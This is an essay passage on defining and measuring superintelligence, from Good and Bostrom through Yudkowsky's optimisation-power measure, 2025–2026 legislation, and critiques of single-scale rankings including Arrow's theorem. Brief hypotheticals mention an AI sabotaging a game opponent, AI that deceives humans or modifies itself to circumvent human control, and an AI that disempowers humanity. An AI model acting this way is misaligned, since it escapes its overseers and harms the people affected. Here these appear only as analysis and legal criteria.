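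Chess shows how much the rule can matter. By 2006 computers always beat unaided humans, but teams of humans and computers could still play better than a computer alone. That advantage started to disappear only around 2016. Good had expected such close partnerships to produce the best intellectual work until someone built an ultraintelligent machine.

Bailey also wondered whether to redefine superintelligence as something humans could never dream of reaching. Otherwise, he thought, people might apply the word to an uploaded human with all human knowledge in short-term memory and better algorithms for creativity. The stricter definition would exclude the upload, but nobody could then tell whether a given machine qualified, for the same reason that Bailey couldn't name a discovery humans could never make.

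### What became of "human-equivalent"

Brown could call a machine human-equivalent if its total was within the human range. Without a total, the term is much harder to apply, because a machine may be far above humans in one field and far below them in another.

In *Beyond AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall instead named stages of development. His main sequence runs from hypohuman AI, below the human range, through diahuman and epihuman AI to hyperhuman AI, which roughly corresponds to superintelligence. "Dia" is Greek for "through" or "across", and the diahuman stage is the period in which AI abilities cross the human range. Hall considered "human-equivalent" misleading for this stage. When he wrote, chess programs had already passed the human range, while programs that read and write had not reached it. "Diahuman" therefore describes a phase of the technology and applies to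 an individual AI only by extension.

Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, a wiki article that he and others last updated in 2016, graded machines separately in each domain:

- subhuman or infrahuman: worse than most humans
- par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others
- weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time
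- strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin
- optimal: impossible to improve on

On this scale, M is strongly superhuman at mathematics and infrahuman at everything else, and it needs no overall grade. (In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers combined similar grades with a measure of breadth in their "Levels of AGI" table.) Yudkowsky had used "human-equivalent" in 1998, but he later dropped it because it suggests a human balance of abilities. An AI that is about as good as a person at conversation will probably be better at arithmetic. He had also found that the phrase "human-level" tended to derail discussions because somebody would always raise this objection.

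Yudkowsky returned to Good's "all" by requiring a superintelligence to be strongly superhuman, "or else at least 'optimal'", in every cognitive domain. He needed the extra clause because some games, such as noughts and crosses, always end in a draw when neither player makes a mistake. A person can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly with a little practice, and no mind can do better than draw against that person, so superintelligence would be impossible without the clause. Yudkowsky noted that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win might sabotage its opponent, but it would then be winning in the real world, a much richer domain.

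Bostrom could treat noughts and crosses as one of the exceptions that the word "practically" allows. Brown's sum doesn't need a special rule for the game, because everyone who has mastered it gets the same points.

The optimal clause still leaves a small gap. Suppose the best humans get 99 per cent of the answers right in some domain and a machine gets 99.9 per cent. Its lead is less than one percentage point, which may not count as a significant margin, and it still makes mistakes, so it isn't optimal either. On a strict reading, this one domain disqualifies it. We could instead count errors, in which case the machine makes a tenth as many. We could also measure speed, since people can add small numbers perfectly but a computer can do it billions of times faster. So whether humans can reach the best possible performance in a domain depends partly on how we measure it.

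### The definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's wording has spread well beyond philosophy. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the head of an AI company who defines superintelligence as surpassing "the best human minds across virtually every field". She also quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warning about a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's "every field" follows Good, but "1000x" makes sense only if smartness has a scale with a meaningful zero. Suleyman (2025), who runs Microsoft's AI division, stays closer to Bostrom's wording in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that.

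The best-known campaign text is the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, released it on 22 October 2025, according to a signatory writing in Asia Times. Senate Legislative Counsel (2026) quoted the call in a draft bill for a moratorium on building AI data centres. An accompanying paragraph describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", though the call itself doesn't define superintelligence.

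"All humans" could mean each person separately or everybody together. In the *Fortune* article *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, Nolan (2025) used the second meaning, writing that superintelligence could exceed the intelligence of "all of humanity". This is a much higher standard, because a machine could be better than every individual physicist and still achieve less than all of them working together.

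*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the campaign essay *Keep the Future Human*, explicitly requires a superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise. It classifies a system that matches or exceeds top experts in essentially every task as only "full" AGI, even though no human has ever had such a range of abilities.

American legislators have set the bar lower. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence outright. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, give an ability test that differs from Good's in every respect:

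| | How many domains or tasks | Margin | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | all | far surpass | any person, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1997 | practically every | much smarter | best human brains |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | essentially all | significantly outperform | all humans |
| Keep the Future Human | all | far surpass | humans, including their collective expertise |
| U.S. Senate bill | most | match or exceed | human performance |
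| Sanders and Casar | a broad range | match or exceed | human performance |

An ordinary competent adult matches human performance across most domains, so the ability tests in both bills describe roughly the human level. Hawley and Blumenthal also require that the AI be able to operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. Under Sanders and Casar's bill, an AI capable of disempowering humanity would count even without passing the ability test, however narrow its other abilities were.

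Their wording also varies. The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is stricter than the summary's "match or exceed". The difference matters because leading AI models already match or exceed most people at mathematics, programming, translation and many other tasks, so the summary's test arguably covers them today.

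There is a reasonable case for a low bar in a preventive law, because a ban that applied only once a machine was far ahead of humanity in nearly every field might come too late to enforce. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar goes further and also covers systems with "precursor" characteristics, which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the ability to deceive humans or to help design biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that any one of the six listed traits is enough. One of them is the capacity to automate AI research, and the sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If one trait is enough, regulators could apply the ban by finding a single dangerous ability, without measuring a system's overall intelligence.

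The US government's definition sets no minimum level of ability. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Giella, the order gives the new term the old one's legal meaning, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An email spam filter would therefore qualify. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition.

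California's governor responded by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from the state, predicted that Congress would keep the term too, except when referring to a frontier language model close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

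## Superintelligence as the power to reach goals

Under Sanders and Casar's bill, an AI that could disempower humanity would count as superintelligent even if it failed the test of ability. In September 1998, four months before Brown posted his definition, Yudkowsky suggested judging minds by their effects. He was answering Finney, who doubted that the goal of superhuman intelligence was well defined.

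### "Better at what?"

Yudkowsky had described a machine that designs a better machine, which then designs an even better one. On 11 September Finney asked, "But better at what?" He argued that the machines had to get better at something more than designing the next machine, or the series would be pointless. He wanted an objective way to tell whether one design was better than another.

He thought IQ tests would probably be adequate at first, but that the fastest way forward might be to build AIs that don't score well on them. His example was the Browns, aliens in the science fiction of Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle who are "idiot savant engineers" and design and build things extremely fast. They might do badly on an IQ test and still be ideal for designing AIs with even more extreme talents. Somebody would have to decide whether to take this approach or develop more general abilities.

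Finney also wondered how he could judge an intelligence greater than his own. He could take problems that took him a week and look for a mind that solved them in a day. But this would only test speed, and he thought more intelligent people also had a depth of understanding that let them deal with problems others couldn't handle at all.

The next day Yudkowsky replied that what defines an SI is "its capability to remake the world". He asked who would care whether an AI was an SI if it turned into Marvin, the robot from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who has a brain the size of a planet and spends his time opening doors. He thought a greater mind would evaluate itself, just as Einstein didn't ask college dropouts to assess his abilities.

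Self-assessment is a weak test, because a mind with poor judgement will also misjudge itself. Einstein's case suggests a better answer to Finney. In 1919 astronomers photographed an eclipse and found that starlight bends round the sun, as general relativity predicts. They could check the prediction even though they couldn't have invented the theory. Similarly, people could see that a machine had remade the world without understanding how it had done so.

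### Checking progress one module at a time

Yudkowsky also had a practical answer to "better at what?" His seed AI would redesign itself one module at a time rather than design a whole new mind. Each module would have simple performance criteria, such as speed, search depth or success on a toy problem, and the AI as a whole would be measured by how well it redesigned modules. He had already noticed that measuring "efficiency at self-enhancement" directly leads to circular logic. He thought this version avoided the problem because the measurements ultimately depended on facts such as whether the new chess module could beat Deep Blue.

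This would let programmers check an AI's progress without grading a mind greater than their own. But it avoids adding up abilities only as long as the modules don't compete. Suppose a redesign lets the chess module look two moves further ahead, but takes memory from the language module, which now misreads more sentences. Both effects are easy to measure, but whether to keep the change again depends on how much chess matters compared with language.

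Yudkowsky expected early AIs to become rather extreme specialists in programming. This didn't worry him, because an AI that went down a dead end could always retrace its path. But to recognise the dead end, the AI would first need some standard for judging its whole mind.

The power to change the world could be that standard. The AI would keep whichever changes let it achieve more, and the task would determine how much each skill counts, so nobody would need to choose the weights. An AI that has to build a dam needs engineering and hardly needs to recognise faces, while one that has to win an election needs to recognise faces much more than it needs engineering. Machine M might therefore be better at proving theorems and N at running a company, and we must decide which goals count before we can rank them overall.

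The best-known formal definition of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the ability to achieve goals "in a wide range of environments" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, 2026). *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes a similar measure of capability, a system's average chance of success across environments. It treats the choice of environments and the standard of success as inputs that physics alone does not determine.

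Another option is to ignore goals and consider how many different outcomes a mind could bring about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that "power" can mean the ability to get what you desire, but that this sense doesn't help predict an agent whose goals we don't know. The paper therefore examines ways to compare the range of outcomes open to an agent, whatever those outcomes are. Marvin might be very powerful in this sense. The drawback for defining superintelligence is that trivial outcomes count as much as important ones. For example, a child arranging pebbles on a beach has far more outcomes to choose from than a president deciding whether to go to war.

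### Smartness and the X17 story

The day after Brown posted his definition, Yudkowsky sent the list an objection and two short scenes of fiction. In *Story: X17* (1999), he said that internet access does not make anyone truly more intelligent, and neither does a pocket computer, fast arithmetic, advice on chess moves, or pencil and paper, which Finney had brought up. He allowed that these aids might add some intelligence if integrated with the rest of the mind, but he doubted even that, because people with photographic memories and "lightning calculators" are not noticeably transhuman.

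Brown's sum would give such people extra points for memory or arithmetic. Yudkowsky's evidence suggests that they should get few, since these gifts have not let them do anything a transhuman might do. Four months earlier, he had expected fast algorithms to produce a large AI Advantage, which is somewhat at odds with this evidence. He could reply that an AI would integrate such algorithms far more closely than a person integrates a calculator, but human lightning calculators already do arithmetic in their heads.

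He called real intelligence "smartness" and said its distinguishing feature was that you cannot write a character who has more of it than you do. If you could predict what a transhuman would do, you would be transhuman yourself.

Both scenes take place in the laboratory of a Baron who has just enhanced a volunteer called X17. In one, X17 says he feels superintelligent. In sixteen seconds he has learned 27 languages and worked out how to play the piano, and he agrees to destroy the Evil Empire because he has nothing better to do.

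In the other version, X17 says, "I think I've been stupid." The Baron complains that he should have learned 27.3 languages by now, and X17 asks how anyone can learn three-tenths of a language, or learn one without hearing it. He refuses the mission and starts rewiring the machine. He explains that such a simple change would already have occurred as a natural mutation if it did no harm, so he expects his brain to lose the ability to form new thoughts within minutes. Yudkowsky had argued in *Algernon's Law* (1996) that any simple, major enhancement of human intelligence must be a net evolutionary disadvantage. The Baron guesses that X17 is afraid of other enhanced people, and then that he means to save himself, but X17 has been adjusting the machine so that its next subject will last a year. He drags the Baron onto the platform.

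Judging by the scenes, the first X17 has gained more by Brown's sum, because he has the languages and the piano. Most readers would still call the second one smarter, since he notices what is wrong with the situation and acts on it before anyone else understands.

Unpredictability is too broad a test of smartness, though. Nobody can predict the product of two 90-digit numbers without working it out, yet Yudkowsky didn't count fast arithmetic as smartness. Nobody can predict a lottery draw either. Yudkowsky also wrote the second X17 himself, so by his own test the character is no smarter than he is. Writers can make characters look cleverer than themselves by spending a week on a remark the character makes in a second, or by choosing the solution before inventing the problem.

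Yudkowsky's later writing fixes the lottery problem by combining unpredictable steps with a predictable result. *Optimization*, a reference page he last edited in May 2026, gives the example of playing chess against the champion Magnus Carlsen. You can't predict his next move, but you can be confident that he will win. A lottery machine's result is as hard to predict as the path of its balls.

### Optimisation power in bits

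Yudkowsky recalled in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he came to this idea by asking what human intelligence had in common with natural selection and with a plot device he had invented for a story. All three steer the future into a small region of what is possible. In October 2008, *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposed a numerical measure of how small that region is.

First, rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. Then find the share *p* of outcomes that are at least as good, in the agent's own ranking, as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power is

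bits = log₂(1 / *p*)

If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and no ties, the scores look like this:

| Outcome achieved | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 in 1,024 | 10 |
| Second best | 1 in 512 | 9 |
| 32nd best | 1 in 32 | 5 |
| 512th best | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| Worst | all | 0 |

Each extra bit means hitting a target half the size. A one-in-a-million result scores about 19.9 bits. Choosing at random would score about 1.4 bits on average, so a low score is weak evidence of skill.

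The measure has several advantages over a list of skills. It needs only a ranking of the outcomes, and it avoids the trouble with ordinal scales because the size of a gap depends on how rare the better outcomes are. Bits also give different domains a common unit. If a mind gets the best of 1,024 outcomes in each of two unrelated problems, its combined result is one in about a million, or 20 bits. The scale has no maximum, although any particular problem has a best possible score.

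A measure of intelligence based on outcomes also isn't tied to human strengths. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky compared using IQ to measure intelligence to the Wright brothers judging their aeroplane by a "Fly-Q" test based on the average pigeon. He also rejected skill at chess as a measure, because in real life a creative player might take the opponent's queen off the board. Under an outcome-based measure, such shortcuts count as long as they get the agent what it wants.

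### Choosing the goals and the outcomes

To calculate a score, we have to know what the agent wants. Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets an unremarkable sequence of heads and tails. A mind that wanted exactly that sequence would score 30 bits, so if we could invent its preferences afterwards, we could count any outcome as a success. Yudkowsky would therefore attribute preferences to a mind only if doing so improves our predictions by more than enough to justify the extra assumption.

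The problem is still there in his recent work. A website accompanying his 2025 book with Nate Soares divides intelligence into prediction and steering. According to If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, there is essentially one good way to score predictions, by the logarithm of the probability that a mind gave to what actually happened. Steering has no such single standard, because minds can aim at different destinations. If Bob ends up with a pineapple pizza, he has steered well if he likes pineapple and badly if he hates it. (Prediction scores also depend on which questions we ask, so they don't remove the choice of domains.)

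An AI's preferences can also limit its score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin won't come up heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, to power its search for any sign that it has been tricked. Its score is at most about one bit, because roughly half of all outcomes would have satisfied it anyway. An AI that can build a Dyson sphere surely qualifies as superintelligent, so the low score is a serious failure of the measure. We could instead score what the AI would achieve if it had harder goals, but then we would be choosing the test problems again.

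The measure also depends on how likely each outcome is without any optimisation. If we treat a win, a draw and a loss as equally likely, Deep Blue's win against Kasparov counts as 1.6 bits. If we instead compare Deep Blue with a program that moves at random and has one chance in ten of finding an adequate move on each of 40 turns, the same win counts as about 133 bits.

Toby, another commenter, posed two problems that each require an output of ten million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may be the same. In the other, the digits must form a music file of a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first problem, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. The song scores fewer because vastly more strings would qualify, yet composing it takes far more intelligence than writing a few lines of code that alternate 0 and 1.

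Yudkowsky answered that the alternating string seems easy only because we see the short program at once. Someone guessing blindly and told only "right" or "wrong" would find it harder than the song. He is right, and this shows that the bits measure the size of the target reliably enough. But a total across several problems would be useless if a trivial program could add ten million bits to it.

### Allowing for resources

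Hanson objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. A later commenter on the same post imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now steer the future better than Einstein could, but nobody would call him more intelligent. The opposite case is a brilliant AI that can't steer anything because it has no connection to the outside world.

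Yudkowsky's next post, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, therefore proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system. This reverses Brown's hardware definition, because a thousandfold increase in hardware now lowers a mind's score unless its results improve too.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) builds up the definition from examples. Deep Blue can win at chess but do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The word "efficient" also distinguishes engineers from natural selection, which works across many domains but far more slowly than engineers do.

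Simply dividing bits by computing operations gives strange results, however. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares a mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations to one that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspected the second was better designed. Blind guessing takes about a trillion tries on average to hit a 40-bit target, so at one operation per guess, the first mind did no better than chance. Hitting an 80-bit target that way would take more than a trillion trillion guesses, but the second mind did it with two trillion operations.

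The same arithmetic helps explain another doubt Finney raised in 1998. He wrote that if intelligence is just a search through possible solutions, ten times the computing power might improve it only modestly. For blind search, ten times the guesses adds 3.3 bits. Yudkowsky had hoped that quantum computers would overcome this limit, but even an ideal quantum computer only doubles the gain for blind search. A mind has to exploit the structure of a problem to do much better.

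Resources also come in different kinds, such as time, memory and experiments, and adding them up requires weights, just as adding abilities does. Economists would use market prices as the weights. Yudkowsky objected that prices are only as sensible as the people who set them, and that they can't be used to measure how intelligent the economy itself is. He admitted that "divide by total resources" was handwaving and that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Some pairs of minds would then have no ranking, as when we compare them field by field.

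*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a recent test that places AI agents in unfamiliar environments, deals with the problem by counting only one resource. It scores agents on how many actions they need, a choice it calls an "opinionated decision". Counting actions penalises trial and error and makes it easy to compare AI systems with people. But an agent's score does not fall if it uses a warehouse of computers to plan each move.

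By 2013 Yudkowsky thought his definition might be the wrong tool for discussing an intelligence explosion, because the size of the target an agent hits corresponds poorly to anything in the historical record. He returned to a view close to his reply to Finney, that if something is powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere, it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. This is convincing for something that powerful, but it doesn't help classify machine N, which is somewhat better than most people at everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, now uses a definition closer to Good's, describing superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones.

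## The view that minds cannot be ranked on one scale

Brown's definition requires a number for each mind, so that we can say which of two minds is more intelligent overall. Some critics say no such number exists. Others accept that we can calculate one but think an equally sensible calculation would rank the same minds differently.

The doubt began with the ranking of humans. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who published a well-known attack on IQ testing in 1981, objected to "grading human beings on a single scale of general capacity". A writer in The New Atlantis finds it disturbing that people now rank AI in the same way. If machines outrank us and people treat a higher rank as a sign of greater worth, our long-term prospects look poor. This is a good reason to dislike the scale, but it doesn't rule out that such a scale might exist.

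### A theory of "betterness"

Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Brown and Yudkowsky in 1998, published *The Betterness Explosion* on his blog Overcoming Bias on 21 June 2011. He imagined someone who discovers a general theory of how to make things better, then uses it to improve himself and the theory until he can make almost anything better, including an army. Hardly anyone worries about this, because making better tea and making better cars take different knowledge. Hanson thought a general theory of intelligence would be much the same as a general theory of betterness. He told a commenter that such theories could exist but were "unlikely to add great power".

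He gave a reason two weeks later, in a post reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that the word "intelligence" covers "basically all mental tasks", that innovations that help with so many things are rare, and that most progress comes from many small improvements. Economics from the Top Down's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020) makes a similar substitution, asking readers to imagine a friend who has just taken a "general performance test". The natural response is to ask what the friend was tested on, much as Finney asked what self-improving machines would be better at.

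One commenter called Hanson's comparison a straw man. He argued that nothing makes teas, planets and girlfriends all better, but that a single mechanism could well support every kind of intelligent behaviour, so improving it would improve them all. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) offers some evidence for this. It points out that larger neural networks with more training data get better at a wide variety of tasks together. For example, GPT-4 beat GPT-2 on both the verbal and the mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college admissions test. But Hanson had predicted that future superintelligences would get their broad abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing power, which is close to what happened.

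Hanson's argument is about what causes ability, and we can add up abilities even if they have nothing in common. Brown thought that general intelligence could rise only if particular abilities did. Hanson doubts that one discovery could raise every ability at once, but he accepts that some minds are more capable than others. In *The Age of Em*, he describes a "smarter" AI as one that can do a wide range of mental tasks better with the same resources (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). In a later interview, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he called any ordinary corporation "a superintelligence of sorts", since it can do much more than any individual.

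### Kelly's missing ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore "a meaningless concept". He complained that Bostrom and others draw intelligence as a single line, like loudness in decibels, with small animals at one end and geniuses at the other. Kelly compared this to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish to humans. Every living species has survived for equally long, so none is higher than the rest.

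Kelly challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel. Zoologists can measure many kinds of animal thinking, but they have no single measure that would rank the animals. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly thought AIs would have similarly uneven abilities, and suggested calling them "extra-human" instead of "superhuman".

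Astral Codex Ten claims that there is a rough order, because humans are smarter than chimps in most ways, chimps are smarter than cows, and cows are smarter than frogs. This list and Kelly's can both be right, because Kelly picked eight animals that are good at very different things, whereas this one leaves out animals that are hard to rank. The post explains the difference by comparing intelligence to physical strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is obviously stronger than the blogger's grandmother, since he would win at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. It is much less clear whether he is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger, who might lift more but lose the boxing match. Similarly, Einstein was smarter than a toddler, but we can't say whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

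Even if intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" has at least one clear meaning, which is better than humans in every dimension. Kelly himself understands this meaning, because he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He supports the prediction with the engineering rule that you cannot optimise everything at once. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs, none of them very well, and after two hundred years of industry no one machine beats an average person at every physical task.

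The trade-off holds if resources are fixed. But a machine can have far more memory and computing power than a brain, and it only has to beat humans, not the best specialised machine for each job. A general AI could lose to a dedicated chess program and still beat every human player. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post that takes the difficulty of generality seriously, also suggests that one could build a good generalist by connecting specialists. It mentions theorems showing that no computable mind can perform well in all environments, but these matter little here because a superintelligence only needs to do well in most environments.

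### The argument from strange intelligence

The most careful version of the view comes from two philosophers, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Their target is what they call the linear model, on which we can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence.
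2. There are very many types of goal and environment, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list these types and give each one a weight.
4. No single capacity underlies success in all of them, so we can't find the missing scale by measuring that capacity.

They conclude that any single number for general intelligence is an artificial composite, which we could equally well have put together differently.

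Many of their opponents accept the definition in the first premise. *Universal Intelligence*, the 2007 paper that sets out Legg and Hutter's formal measure, starts from almost the same idea. Legg and Hutter also concede that the environments can't all count equally, because there are infinitely many of them, but they give simpler environments more weight. The dispute is about whether any choice of weights is justified well enough.

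Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the variety of goals and environments partly with human failures. Our plans fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space and at the centre of a star. We can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads. Calling a language model stupid after putting its server in the desert without power is as unfair as it would be for a dolphin to judge us by how well we echolocate.

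In their case against weights, they describe a method very close to Brown's. It divides the cognitive landscape into types of task, weights the types, scores a system on each one and combines the scores. They even allow a formula that gives a low total to a mind that is hopeless at important tasks, which Brown's sum doesn't do. They say that if one such model, "Model X", gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

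A real underlying capacity could break the tie between the two models. The authors doubt that there is one, and use vision as an example. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes extremely complex processing, but there's no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. If we leave vision out, however, we lose a large part of human thought and much of what AI researchers have worked on. IQ tests don't help, because they were designed for one species. Language models can score above the human average without having the broad competence that such a score suggests in a person. (Whether human abilities vary together because of a common capacity is a separate question of evidence.)

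Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Models X and Y can give different rankings of machines M and N, which are strong in different domains, but both must rank N above Human A, because N is ahead in all four domains. The authors come close to admitting this when they say that chess machines are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". In a passage they criticise, Bostrom similarly wrote that the AI of 2014 was far below humans "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He didn't need to know which metric was right, as long as the reasonable ones agreed.

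Different weightings may agree quite often. Suppose we can't settle the exact weights for mathematics, language, social judgement and planning, but we agree that each should count for between 10 and 40 per cent of the total. M and N then each have a higher total than both humans with any weights in that range. Only two of the six pairs remain undecided, A against B and M against N, whereas comparing domain by domain ranked just one pair, N above A. The range is also a choice, but people who would never agree on exact weights might agree on a range. The calculation still lets M's mathematical ability make up for its weaknesses, which some people will reject.

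The paper does raise a problem for claims about growth. The vertical axis on a graph of an intelligence explosion is supposed to show intelligence, but the authors point out that if minds have no overall ranking, whatever grows exponentially on the graph can't be intelligence. Brown's formula for progress has the same problem. In it, doubling intelligence doubles the rate of progress, but even a complete ranking of minds wouldn't define what it means to double intelligence.

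The authors build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who expects "savant systems" that are far above us in some areas and far below us in others. Brown's "idiot-savant" entity was one of these. The authors, who note that many autistic people object to such labels, prefer to call AI "strange intelligence", in contrast with the "familiar intelligence" of minds like ours. They conclude that we can't infer from an excellent IQ score that a system has general intelligence, or from a bizarre mistake on one task that it lacks it.

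These lessons are sensible, but they don't depend on rejecting a single scale. The authors say that on a linear model, one egregious error, such as mistaking a strawberry for a poodle, would prove that a system is nowhere near our level. That would follow only if the scale ranked tasks by difficulty and anyone who could do a hard task could also do every easier one. Brown's scale is a total across tasks, so a zero or a brilliant success on one small task out of a thousand barely changes it.

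They also predict that humans will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. A different architecture makes a different profile of abilities likely, but even a very different profile can be higher than ours in every domain. A machine that scored 300 in mathematics and 130 in the other three domains would have an odd balance of abilities by human standards, and it would beat both A and B in every domain.

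### Arrow's theorem, with domains as voters

A mathematical argument also supports the critics. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining people's preferences into one collective ranking. It applies to ability profiles too if we treat each problem domain as a voter and each mind as a candidate. The only information we then have is the order of the minds in each domain.

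The majority circle among minds X, Y and Z is an example. Written as rankings, their abilities look like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | X | Y | Z |
| Face recognition | Y | Z | X |
| Mathematics | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y in two domains, Y beats Z in two, and Z beats X in two. We might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid such results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions that Arrow thought a good rule should meet. Translated into minds and domains, they are:

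- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces an overall ranking, possibly with ties but without circles.
- A mind that is ahead of another in every domain is also ahead overall.
- There is no "dictator", a domain whose leader always comes out ahead overall.
- The overall order of two minds depends only on their order in each domain, and not on how they compare with some third mind.

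Arrow proved that for three or more minds and any finite number of domains, no rule meets all five.

The last condition is the least obvious. One rule that breaks it gives each mind three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Under this rule, X, Y and Z tie with six points each. If an injury then drops Z to last place in face recognition, X moves up to second and has seven points, while Y still has six. X now ranks above Y, although neither of them has changed and Y is still better at recognising faces. Leaderboards that rank AI systems by their average place across several tests can change in the same way when a weak competitor joins or leaves.

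We could drop the ban on dictators and rank minds by one domain alone. That would be a strange way to define intelligence in general, though it is reasonable for some purposes. For example, Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the ability to design machines, so a ranking by that ability would suit it.

We could also loosen the demand for a complete ranking. The encyclopedia describes a result by the philosopher Allan Gibbard about rules that avoid circles of clear wins but are less strict about ties. If such a rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators, there must be a group of domains that each have a veto. One mind ranks above another if it leads in all of the group's domains, and never if it trails in any of them. Treating all domains alike means including every domain in the group, so the rule becomes superiority in every domain. Its ties are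 odd, because N ties with Human B, who is better at mathematics, and B ties with A, yet N is clearly ahead of A. It is more natural to say that we can't compare N with B than to call them equal.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, applied election theory directly to AI agents. The agents are candidates, and each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it. With infinitely many environments, Arrow's conditions no longer conflict, and an ultrafilter can satisfy them by specifying which sets of environments are decisive. If the environments are split into two sets, exactly one is decisive. Any set that contains a decisive set is also decisive, and so is the overlap of two decisive sets. One agent ranks above another if it earns more reward in every environment of a decisive set.

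This rules out circular rankings. If X beats Y in one decisive set and Y beats Z in another, then X beats Z in the overlap, which is also decisive. With finitely many domains, the decisive sets are always those that contain one particular domain, so that domain alone determines the ranking. With infinitely many, some ultrafilters avoid this, but nobody can write down such an ultrafilter explicitly. Different ultrafilters would also rank the same agents differently, which is the same objection critics raise against weights.

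*(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022) proves a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem for algorithms that learn from several environments at once. The result holds even when the algorithm can choose among infinitely many models.

### Comparable scores, grades and price indexes

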